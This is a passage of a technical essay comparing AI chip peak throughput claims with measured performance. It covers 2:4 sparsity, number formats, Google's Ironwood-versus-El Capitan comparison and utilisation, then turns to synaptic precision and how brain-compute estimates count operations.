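The smaller ratio may be due to a limit on how fast inputs can reach the matrix unit. A sparse multiplication uses only two of every four inputs, but all four have to reach the unit before it can select the two it needs. At full sparse speed, the unit therefore needs inputs twice as fast as at full dense speed. If Blackwell's wiring was already at its limit at 20 PFLOPS sparse, adding multipliers to the B300 would have raised only the dense peak.

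### What pruning does to accuracy

In early tests at NVIDIA, Mishra and colleagues pruned and retrained twenty image classifiers, and all of them stayed within about half a percentage point of their original accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard test case, scored 76.1% dense and 76.2% sparse. Some small, efficient networks lost accuracy at first. MobileNet v2 fell from 71.6% to 69.6%, but recovered fully when the researchers rearranged its weights before pruning so that large ones no longer shared a group. A large version of BERT, an early language model, scored 91.9 on a question-answering test before and after pruning.

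This method required a second training run as long as the first. For BERT, that meant repeating the pre-training on a large body of text, because the later training on specific tasks was too short to restore the model's accuracy. Doubling the training time is tolerable for an image classifier, but pre-training a large language model is so expensive that later researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

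Pruning without retraining mostly fails. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) applied 2:4 pruning to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. Its average score on four tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with the best of three existing methods, and to 19.0 with the worst. The average for Seed-OSS-36B, a model of similar size, fell from 73.9 to 65.2 with the best method.

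A moderate amount of retraining helps, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, all running in FP8. The table gives their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and their score on 250 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K test. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B (FP8) | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
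|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 3% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 31% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63% |

The last row is Sparse-Llama, which another group released in 2024. The test has only 250 problems, so Sparse-Llama's lead over the dense version is probably noise, but it can clearly do arithmetic again. The model retrained on 1 billion tokens has almost the same perplexity as Sparse-Llama but solves half as many problems. Researchers commonly judge pruned models by perplexity, so some published claims of recovery are probably too optimistic. The two retrained models learned from different data, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

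Qin also explains why pruning does more damage than rounding to a shorter format. If the weights follow a bell curve, the two smallest of every four hold about 13% of the sum of the squared weights. Deleting them causes a relative error of √0.13, or 36%, no matter how precisely the chip stores the other two. Rounding errors halve with every extra bit. Two remaining 8-bit weights and their position codes take 20 bits, or 5 bits for each of the original four weights. Storing all four as 5-bit integers takes the same space but causes an error of 5.5%.

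### How much speed it buys

On an H100, sparse 16-bit and dense FP8 arithmetic have the same peak, 1,979 TFLOPS. Qin timed both on the matrix sizes in Llama 3.1 8B, and sparse 16-bit ran at 74% of the speed of dense FP8. Its errors before retraining were also five to sixteen times as large across the matrices in two 8-billion-weight models. Sparsity is therefore a poor choice when a shorter format is available.

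The H100 has no floating-point format shorter than FP8, so beyond FP8 only sparsity can raise the peak figure. Adding sparsity to FP8 made the matrix multiplications 1.42 times as fast, well short of the doubling on the specification sheet. The complete model gained less because attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, did not speed up. Sparse-Llama in FP8 processed prompts 27% faster than the dense model and generated text for 64 simultaneous requests 16% faster. Its weights took up 6.1 gibibytes of memory, down from 8.5. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same software ran the sparse model no faster than the dense one.

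Blackwell's FP4 mode uses a different pattern, which Qin found more damaging to the model. The hardware divides each group of eight weights into four neighbouring pairs and keeps two whole pairs, so it can discard a large weight because its neighbour is small. On a workstation version of Blackwell, sparse FP4 was 1.4 times as fast as dense FP4. But after retraining on 1 billion tokens, the sparse model solved only 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense FP4 version. Sparse-Llama could not serve as a shortcut, because converting it to the paired pattern discards a third of its trained weights.

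Lee and colleagues found that sparse multiplication on a B200 approached twice the dense speed when the chip processed many tokens together, but could be slower than dense multiplication when it processed few. To limit the loss of accuracy, their method prunes half of each feed-forward matrix to the 2:4 pattern and leaves the other half dense. Even if the pruned half runs twice as fast, those layers take 75% of the original time, which limits their speedup to 1.33 times. The measured speedup for the whole model was up to 1.2 times. Qwen3-32B's average score fell from 71.7 to 70.8 without retraining.

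### Whether anyone uses it

Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that "no one uses" 2:4 sparsity. As a description of how companies ran language models, this was a slight exaggeration. Qin reports that in 2026 vLLM, the software that produced the 27% gain, and LLM Compressor removed their 2:4 support because few users relied on it. Both are among the most widely used open-source tools for running compressed language models.

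However, NVIDIA has supported structured sparsity in every generation of data-centre chip since the A100, and Lee and colleagues note that AMD and Meta support it in theirs. This is weak evidence of use, since chipmakers have reason to include a feature that doubles the advertised peak even if few customers use it. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2023 search-engine application as a successful use, though it needed a lot of training.

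The better case for sparsity is that zeros can come from activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, as well as from pruned weights. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, a 2025 paper, uses an activation function called squared ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) applies the same function to pre-training and reports that over 90% of activations are then zero, with little effect on model quality.

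If 90% of activations were zero and the zeros fell independently, only about 0.4% of groups of four would contain more than two non-zero values, so enforcing the 2:4 pattern would delete almost nothing. But some features are active much more often than others, so the 2025 method handles about 5% of features densely. It also trains densely for the first thousand steps, when only about half of the activations are zero. Its drawback is that the model has to use squared ReLU.

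NVIDIA has adopted this approach in Rubin. The chip still uses a 2:4 pattern, but it can create the zeros while the model runs, so nobody has to prune or retrain the weights. In NVIDIA's account of attention on Rubin, the chip first calculates a full set of scores for how relevant each earlier token is. It then compresses the scores into 2:4 form and records the positions of the ones it keeps. The next two steps, which turn the scores into proportions and use them to combine information from the earlier tokens, work only on the remaining scores.

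According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA says this makes those two steps about twice as fast. NVIDIA also applies sparsity to the other main layers of a language model by skipping values near zero. It claims that most models need no changes or fine-tuning, and that users can turn the feature on with a single setting.

Qin's measurements on earlier chips partly support the claim about attention. Of everything Qin pruned, attention scores came closest to matching the accuracy of a shorter dense format. Keeping the best two of every four scores sometimes helped a model find information in a long text, but never improved the maths results. Selecting and compressing the scores in software took so long that attention ran at about half its dense speed, though Rubin's dedicated hardware could solve this problem.

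The broader claim, that most models can run sparse throughout without retraining, needs more evidence. NVIDIA showed benchmark results in which sparse models performed about as well as dense ones. It also showed two nearly identical generated images, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked example. Skipping small activations may well do less harm than deleting weights, but the poor results for pruned weights in Llama and Qwen are a good reason to want independent tests.

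## From a chip's peak to a system's measured speed

The advertised speed of a system with many accelerators is usually one chip's peak multiplied by the number of chips. Google's figure of 42.5 exaflops (FP8, dense) for a pod, or linked group, of 9,216 Ironwood chips is an example. A system figure therefore depends on the number format and the treatment of zeros, just as a chip's peak does, and also on what the maker counts as one chip.

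### Packages and dies

A large accelerator may now consist of several dies, which are pieces cut from a silicon wafer. They share one package, the component that sits on the circuit board. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks hold 72 packages of two dies each, and the company named them NVL72 after the number of packages. In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies instead, starting with Rubin. Patel and colleagues reported that the first Rubin rack would be called NVL144, even though it too would hold 72 packages.

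The change did not last. NVIDIA (2026) calls the rack Vera Rubin NVL72 in an account of the company's benchmark results from November, and Tom's Hardware had already used that name when the rack launched at the CES trade show in January.

At 35 PFLOPS per package (FP4, dense), the rack totals 2.5 exaflops under either count. But anyone who divided that total by the 144 in the old name would get 17.5 PFLOPS for "one Rubin", only slightly more than the 15 PFLOPS of a Blackwell Ultra package, when the gain per package is actually 2.3-fold. The next rack's name could cause more confusion. NVIDIA announced Rubin Ultra as NVL576, for 144 packages of four dies each. Counting packages would change the name to NVL144, which NVIDIA had already announced for a rack with half as many packages.

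*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) counts TPUs by package, so Ironwood's two compute dies count as one TPU. It also reports that the peak of a full pod rose about 3,600-fold between 2017 and 2025. That figure compares the BF16 peak of the first pod, which had no 8-bit arithmetic, with the FP8 peak of the latest. If BF16 is used for both pods, the gain is about 1,800-fold.

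### Ironwood and El Capitan

When Google introduced Ironwood in April 2025, it said that a full pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. El Capitan's designers optimised it for high-precision simulation.

The claim came from dividing the Ironwood pod's 42.5 exaflops by El Capitan's 1.742. Google's launch post, *Introducing Ironwood TPUs and new innovations in AI Hypercomputer* (Lohmeyer and Elissaios, 2025), gave the pod's speed without a number format. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the pod's figure was for FP8, while El Capitan's was for FP64. In *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips*, ITdaily wrote that the comparison was so far off that it was hard to believe Google had made it in good faith.

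Google's number is the chip's FP8 peak times 9,216, though both outlets described it as a test result. El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops, by contrast, is a speed the machine sustained while solving a problem. Google had therefore compared a theoretical ceiling with a measurement, as well as mismatching the formats. Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform objected to both problems and called it "a perfectly silly comparison", according to TechRadar's *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best*.

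Prickett Morgan then compared the two machines at their peaks in the same formats:

| | Ironwood pod | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 9,216 | 44,544 |
| 16-bit peak (exaflops) | 21.26 | 43.68 |
| FP8 peak (exaflops) | 42.52 | 87.36 |
| Cost to build | $445 million (estimate) | $600 million |

On this comparison El Capitan is about twice as fast as the pod. El Capitan's 87.36 exaflops is a dense figure. Divided among 44,544 accelerators, it comes to 1.96 PFLOPS each, which matches the dense FP8 peak that AMD lists for the MI300A, the chip it makes for El Capitan. AMD lists the sparse peak as 3.92 PFLOPS, which would have put El Capitan at about four times the pod.

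The change from 24 times as fast to half as fast is 50-fold, and most of it comes from the number format. An MI300A's dense FP8 peak is 32 times its FP64 peak on vector units. The remaining factor of about 1.6 is the ratio of El Capitan's FP64 peak on those units, 2.73 exaflops, to the 1.742 exaflops it sustained.

In dense FP8, one Ironwood chip is still 2.4 times as fast as one of El Capitan's MI300A accelerators, but El Capitan has almost five times as many accelerators as the Ironwood pod. Prickett Morgan considers El Capitan the better value, at $14 per 16-bit teraflops against $21 for the pod. But the pod's cost is an estimate, and he notes that nobody gets better prices on supercomputers than the US Department of Energy. The two machines' matrix units cannot be compared in native FP64, because Jouppi and colleagues list only BF16 and FP8 for Ironwood's.

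### HPL and HPL-MxP

El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops is its score on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark that determines the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. HPL solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64. With n unknowns, the standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Nearly all the work is multiplying large matrices, which accelerators do well, so HPL is one of the easier tests for getting close to a system's peak.

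HPL-MxP, where MxP stands for mixed precision, asks for an equally accurate answer but lets the machine do most of the work in a shorter format:

1. Factor the matrix in a format such as FP16, and use the factors to get an approximate solution quickly.
2. Put that solution back into the original equations in FP64 and calculate how far off it is.
3. Use the factors from the first step to estimate a correction, and add it to the solution.
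4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error is as small as FP64 arithmetic would have left it.

The factoring takes about ⅔n³ operations, while each round of correction takes a small multiple of n², so for large n almost all the arithmetic runs at the speed of the short format. The score is still ⅔n³ divided by the running time, which counts the work as FP64, much as NVIDIA's emulated FP64 figure does.

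El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP in June 2025, 9.6 times its HPL score at the time. This fits Prickett Morgan's rule of thumb that mixed precision gains about an order of magnitude. Both benchmarks are dominated by matrix multiplication. The HPL-MxP score is 38% of the machine's dense FP16 peak. The HPL score is 64% of its FP64 peak on vector units but 32% of its FP64 peak on matrix units, because the matrix peak is twice as high. A percentage of peak is therefore ambiguous unless the peak is specified.

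### Why programs fall short

A chip may be unable to hold the boost clock that its peak assumes, because running all its multipliers at that speed can take more power than its limit allows. The power needed depends partly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying random values, so a speed test on matrices full of zeros can overstate the chip's speed on typical data, even without structured sparsity.

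Memory bandwidth is often a much tighter limit. Between 2017 and 2025, the 16-bit peak of Google's training chips rose 50-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only about tenfold, from 700 to 7,300 gigabytes per second. To run at its peak, the 2017 chip had to use each 16-bit number it fetched from memory in about 130 operations, while the 2025 chip, Ironwood, has to use each one in about 630.

Generating text for a single user uses only a small fraction of a chip's peak throughput, because the model uses each weight in just one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per token. Ironwood can fetch 7.3 trillion 8-bit weights per second, which limits it to 14.6 TFLOPS, or 0.3% of its dense FP8 peak. Serving many users together raises this limit because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every request. By this simple calculation, about 316 simultaneous requests would keep the arithmetic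 units busy.

This makes users wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for a Vera Rubin NVL72 on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 per second, and for a tenth of requests the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive. With five simultaneous requests, a system of the same type produced 804 tokens per second, and each user received 161. The hardware's peak was the same in both cases, but total output differed by a factor of 61.

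Small matrices also leave multipliers idle, so building multipliers into larger grids raises a chip's peak but makes it harder to reach. Ironwood's BF16 matrix units are grids of 256 by 256 multipliers. A matrix 300 numbers wide needs two passes through such a grid, and the second pass leaves most of the columns idle, so the work uses only 59% of the available capacity.

Measured speed also depends on work that matrix units cannot do. Attention alternates between matrix multiplication and softmax, which turns scores into proportions by calculating exponentials. According to Patel and colleagues, softmax on the H100 takes half as many clock cycles as the matrix multiplications do in BF16. Moving the multiplications to FP8 halves their time but not softmax's, so the two then take equally long. If the steps run one after the other, attention becomes 1.5 times as fast rather than twice as fast,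 and the matrix units sit idle half the time. Programmers can overlap the steps, but never perfectly. NVIDIA responded by making the softmax circuits in Blackwell Ultra 2.5 times as fast as those in the original Blackwell, an improvement that no FLOP/s figure includes.

When a model is too large for one chip, the chips that share it also have to send numbers to each other, over links that are slower than memory. NVIDIA advertises 1.8 terabytes per second for a Blackwell chip's links, which is the total for both directions. Each direction carries 0.9 terabytes per second, about a ninth of the chip's memory bandwidth. Google gives link speeds in one direction only, following the convention for computer networks, as Jouppi and colleagues explain. Its Ironwood chip has six links of 100 gigabytes per second each, which together provide about a twelfth of its memory bandwidth.

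The number of chips that share fast links can matter more than the chip itself. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an investor's analysis, cites measurements of the B200 running the language model DeepSeek R1. Each B200 handled 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that connects 72 of them.

### How much of the peak remains

Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a real workload achieves. Well-optimised AI workloads typically reach 35–50%, and less careful ones 10–20%. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s and achieved 38–43% of their dense BF16 peak. At 40% utilisation, matching a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16 takes about two and a half H100s, compared with about one at peak.

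Utilisation tends to be lower in shorter formats, because the peak doubles but the obstacles to reaching it do not shrink to match. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on H800s, export versions of the H100 with the same 8-bit and 16-bit peaks, and did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. The published size of the run allows an estimate of utilisation. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The run took 2.66 million chip-hours, so the average chip did about 340 TFLOPS. That is 35% of the dense BF16 peak, but only 17% of the dense FP8 peak. The estimate leaves out attention, so the true shares were somewhat higher.

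Serving a model can use far less of the peak than training it. R1 has the same structure as V3 and needs about 74 billion operations per token, again not counting attention. At 4,130 tokens per second, a B200 in the 72-chip rack therefore runs at about 306 TFLOPS, or 7% of its dense FP8 peak. In the eight-chip server, it reaches less than 2%. These shares are too low if the measurements count only output tokens, not input tokens.

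Utilisation is easy to confuse with goodput, for which Google publishes much higher percentages. Jouppi and colleagues give 93% for training Gemini 2.5 and 97% for Gemini 1.0. Goodput in this sense compares a run's actual progress with what it would have made without failures and restarts, and is not measured against the chip's peak. A system with 40% utilisation in normal operation and 93% goodput achieves about 37% of its peak over the whole run.

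Some of the operations that a chip completes may be redundant. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. When only the chips' own memory held earlier results, 60% of the prompt-reading work repeated calculations from earlier in the same session. Adding shared storage for those results raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA has an interest in that conclusion, but the waste is real, and a utilisation figure would count the repeated calculations as work done.

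### An index of inference capacity

FLOP/s only loosely predicts the output of a system that serves models, so Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index accounts for memory and inter-chip communication as well as arithmetic. It holds the workload fixed and estimates how much of it each chip can serve. Its unit is one GB300, which is NVIDIA's name for the B300 when it comes with the company's Grace processor.

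The workload in the headline results is agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps and carries a growing history from one step to the next. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this workload, although its dense 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. The GB300 ranks higher on both measures, but the ratio between the chips is about ten times as large on the workload. H100-equivalents, a common unit for adding up different chips, use only the 8-bit ratio and would therefore count the GB300 as 2.5 H100s.

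Part of the difference could come from FP4, which the H100 lacks. The GB300's dense FP4 peak is 7.6 times the H100's dense FP8 peak, which leaves a factor of more than three unexplained. Another part comes from the links between chips. The GB300 has about 1.9 times as much modelled capacity in a rack of 72 as in a group of eight. Its arithmetic peak is practically the same in both, so a ranking by peak FLOP/s per chip would not show this difference.

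Extra memory can increase the number of simultaneous requests more than proportionally. Suppose a model's weights fill 600 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves 40 for the histories of the conversations in progress. Eight B300s have 2,304, which leaves 1,704. The B300s have 3.6 times the memory but room for more than 40 times as much history, so they can use each fetched weight for many more requests at once. A smaller model would show a much smaller gain, so the factor of 25 is specific to the workloads in the index and doesn't describe the chip in general.

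Other evidence points the same way, though none of it tests the number directly. NVIDIA reports that on AgentPerf, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, a rack of GB300s ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper, the design behind the H100. That is a vendor's best case, and it compares performance per megawatt rather than per chip. The 4.4-fold difference between the two B200 systems running R1 is more than twice the 1.9-fold difference in the index, which shows how much the answer varies with the model and with the speed each user expects.

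The choice of measure also changes the apparent pace of progress. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales data and finds that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while total 8-bit compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Tracking only FLOP/s would therefore have understated the growth in what the installed chips could do for AI agents.

However, an index of hardware misses speed gains that come from software. In February 2026, AMD's MI355X served the language model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per chip. By May, the chip's peak throughput hadn't changed, but it was serving the same model at 3,660 tokens per second, according to Wing VC, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program for running models.

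## How precise brain signals are and which operations brain estimates count

A brain estimate also assumes a number format and a rule for counting zeros, though people who quote the estimate rarely mention either. Carlsmith's lowest budget is one FLOP for each spike through a synapse. He specifies an 8-bit FLOP, then says he will leave out the precision from there on. The 8 bits were a guess. He had collected several estimates of how finely synapses and neurons can distinguish values, and none was above 7 bits.

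### Measuring synapses by their size

Many synapses in the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, sit on spines, small protrusions with a rounded head on the receiving neuron's branches. A larger spine head generally means a stronger synapse. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used this link to estimate how precisely the brain sets synaptic strength. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus containing 287 complete spines.

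In a few places, one neuron's output fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving branch, so learning should have given them the same strength. Any difference in their sizes therefore shows how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

The team found 17 such pairs, seven of them in two other rats. The typical spread within a pair (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 8.3%. For synapses from one fibre onto different branches it was 39%, and those matched no better than random pairs. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of sizes that fit into this range depends on how far apart two sizes must be for an ideal observer to tell them apart. With a success rate of 69%, a common threshold in studies of perception, the calculation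 is:

number of sizes = log(60) ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

In a bell curve, 69% of values fall within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Distinguishing 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits.

Each synapse size is about 17% larger than the one before, so the spacing is closer to that of a floating-point format than to INT8's even steps. Neighbouring values in the E5M2 layout of FP8 mostly differ by 14% to 25%, which is about as fine as the steps between synapse sizes. FP4 is coarser, with gaps of 33% to 100% between neighbouring positive values.

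Bartol and colleagues presented 26 sizes as a minimum, but later work from the same laboratory counted 24, with a standard error of 5.4. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spines from the same block into bins that did not overlap, skipping any gaps in the range. Their 24 sizes would give 4.59 bits if all were equally common, but give 4.1 bits at the frequencies observed. The older method is also more sensitive to extreme values. Adding one very large spine from another data set raises its count from 26 to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25.

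The spread within pairs was 12% in the newer paper, up from 8.3%. Most of the increase probably comes from dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the standard deviation, which makes the result √2 times as large for a pair (8.3% × √2 = 11.7%). Using 12% in the 2015 calculation gives only 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

The well-known figure of 4.7 bits is near the top of the range, and estimates from other tissue are lower. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) reports 6.5 sizes (2.7 bits) in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and 12.9 sizes (3.7 bits) after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* (Samavat and colleagues, 2022) counts bins in the same region and reports five sizes before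 potentiation and ten within half an hour of it, an increase that lasted at least two hours. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal across mammalian brains* uses a different statistical method and reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine.

### Why one spike cannot reveal a synapse's strength

A spike that reaches a synapse often has no effect. Synapses pass signals on by releasing packets of a chemical transmitter, and each spike causes a release only with some probability. Carlsmith cites average probabilities from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average over to reach a spread of 8.3% if this were the only source of noise. For a release probability p:

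spikes needed = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

It takes 145 spikes at a probability of 0.5 and 1,306 at a probability of 0.1. At one spike per second, those spikes would arrive over two and a half to 22 minutes. At 0.1 spikes per second, the lower of Carlsmith's two rates, 1,306 spikes would take more than three and a half hours. Bartol and colleagues propose that the spine averages over such periods, and point to an enzyme in it that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

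The same noise limits how precisely a synapse's strength can be read. If a spike either triggers neurotransmitter release or doesn't, it can convey at most one bit about the synapse, however precisely the brain has set the synapse's size.

A simulation could imitate this unreliability with little compute. Carlsmith notes that the probabilities seem to follow a simple distribution, and that many neural network models leave the noise out. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the noise in more complicated ways. If it does, simulating each spike would take more compute.

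### The precision of a neuron's sum

A neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, and the sum can be much more precise than any single input. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong synapses, each receiving one spike per second. About 200 spikes arrive in 20 milliseconds. If each spike has a 20% chance of causing a release, the neuron receives 40 releases on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, or 14% of the mean, compared with 200% for a single spike.

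The sum also has limited precision. Christof Koch estimated in 1999 that noise limits the resolution of a neuron's voltage to about one part in 100 at best, which is between 6 and 7 bits. But a computer may need more bits than that while computing the sum. Adding 200 whole numbers between 1 and 26 without rounding takes 13 bits, although each number fits into 5. Matrix units therefore keep the running sum in a longer format than the inputs. The format in a chip's specification is that of the inputs, so measurements of synapse size are evidence about that format but provide little evidence about the sum.

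They are also weak evidence for Carlsmith's higher budgets, which cover more than adding a weight. Calculating a neuron's voltage in 0.1-millisecond steps means adding many tiny changes, and an 8-bit sum could round each one to zero.

Spine size is an imperfect measure of what a synapse stores. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* notes that spine size correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with the size of the electrical response. A synapse's location also stores information, because learning can change which neurons connect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting possible states gives the capacity available to an ideal observer who can inspect each synapse directly. A brain, however, has to retrieve the information through the firing of its neurons.

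Coarse synapses may reduce a network's storage capacity very little. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that synapses with a limited number of strengths store about as much as continuously adjustable ones, provided each neuron has fewer than a critical number of synapses, which is comparable to the number per neuron in real brains. Theory for whole networks is less developed. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections as a whole, and builds one for simple memory networks.

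### Turning bits into operations

Some early estimators worked in bits, so their results depend on how they converted bits into operations. In 1996, Robert Freitas assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times per second. At one bit per firing, that makes 10^14 bits per second. Freitas divided this by 64, the word length of the largest supercomputers at the time, and got 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second, or "about one teraflop".

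Bostrom's 1998 estimate treats bits in almost the opposite way. Bostrom multiplied 5 × 10^14 synapses by 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second. He then rounded this to 10^17 and called the result operations, without dividing by a word length.

Freitas's teraflop is thus a 64-bit figure. The H100's dense FP64 peak on matrix units is 67 TFLOPS, 43 times as high. With 8-bit words, the same flow of bits takes 1.25 × 10^13 operations per second, and the H100's dense FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOPS is 158 times that. Dividing the FP8 peak by the original 64-bit estimate would give 1,267, which is eight times too high.

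For each spike through a synapse, Bostrom counts five operations and Freitas counts one sixty-fourth of an operation, a 320-fold difference. Their synapse counts and firing rates together account for another factor of 500, so how they convert spikes to operations matters almost as much as those two inputs combined.

Neither conversion is convincing. Freitas's conversion implies that one 64-bit operation can handle spikes at 64 synapses, but an ordinary addition adds one weight to one sum. Bostrom's implies that a 5-bit signal needs five operations, although an 8-bit multiplier handles it in one. Carlsmith's approach avoids both problems by counting one operation per event, in a format with enough bits to hold the values. Counting this way would change Freitas's result to 10^14 operations per second and Bostrom's to 5 × 10^16.

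### Precision in the energy limit

Word length also determines how many operations fit within Carlsmith's physical limit of 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. An ordinary FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least n bits unless the computer saves an input. A computer with the brain's power and temperature could therefore do at most about 2 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second, 9 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or 10^20 64-bit operations per second.

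Real multipliers also erase bits at intermediate steps. In a 2011 comparison that Carlsmith cites, Hänninen and colleagues found that the most efficient digital design erases 8n² bits for an n-bit multiplication, or 128 bits at 4-bit precision and 512 at 8-bit. This lowers the limits to about 5 × 10^19 and 10^19. Moving from 4 bits to 8 now divides the limit by four instead of two, for the same reason that a multiplier's area grows with the square of its word length.

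Today's chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and an 8-bit digital multiplier has about 3,000 transistors. If each switched once per multiplication, the limit would be about 2 × 10^18 operations per second, only about twenty times the top of Carlsmith's main range. But this limit applies to digital computers, and the brain need not work like one. An analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit values with four to eight transistors, so Carlsmith gives the figures for digital multipliers little weight.

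### Spikes and time steps

Whether a brain estimate counts operations on zeros changes the result far more than whether it assumes 4 or 8 bits. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike per second, Carlsmith's method counts 10^14 events per second and nothing for synapses while they receive no spike, which he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption".

A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond performs 10^17 multiply-accumulates per second. Each one multiplies a weight by 1 if a spike has arrived and by 0 if not, and 999 out of 1,000 multiply by 0.

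| What the simulation computes | Multiply-accumulates per second | H100s at FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses with an arriving spike | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| All synapses, every millisecond | 10^17 | 101 |
| The same, with half skipped by 2:4 sparsity | 5 × 10^16 | 51 |
| All synapses, every tenth of a millisecond | 10^18 | 1,011 |

The first row allows one multiply-accumulate per event, although Carlsmith counts only one FLOP. A spike is all or nothing, so adding its weight requires no multiplication, but the smallest operation a matrix unit can perform is a multiply-accumulate. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so an H100 can process at most 989 trillion events per second in dense FP8.

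The hardware's 2:4 sparsity recovers very little of the thousandfold difference between the first two rows. On chips before Rubin, it works only on pruned weights, while the zeros in a brain simulation are in the inputs and change every millisecond. Pruning the weights would delete half the synapses, and 99.9% of the remaining multiplications would still be by zero. Rubin can compress some inputs while a model runs. Spikes are so rare that a group of four inputs would hardly ever contain more than two, but Rubin would still skip only half of the multiplications.

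Software can skip nearly all synapse updates. A brain simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 updates neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives. A simple neuron model takes 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, so 10^11 neurons would need between 5 × 10^14 and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The neurons would then need more compute than the synapses, which would take 10^14 FLOP/s. In practice the savings may be smaller, since the same group estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

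Skipping zeros also reduces memory traffic, which is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. With 8-bit weights, reading 10^14 weights per second takes the memory bandwidth of 14 Ironwood chips, while the arithmetic needs less than a twentieth of one chip. Reading every weight once per millisecond takes about 13,700 chips, compared with 43 for the arithmetic.

### Whether the sparse peak is a fair match

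These counts suggest an argument for using dense peaks. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out inactive synapses, but a sparse peak includes multiplications that the chip skips. Dividing the sparse peak by the estimate therefore counts skipped work for the chip but not for the brain.

There are two consistent ways to compare the chip with the brain. If we count only the work performed, an H100 does 9.9 × 10^14 multiply-accumulates per second in dense FP8, about ten times the 10^14 events per second in the example. If we also count skipped work, the H100's sparse peak is 2 × 10^15 per second and the brain's total is 10^17, so the chip reaches a fiftieth of the brain's total. Dividing the sparse peak by the event count mixes the two methods and gives a factor of twenty, which is higher than either consistent result.

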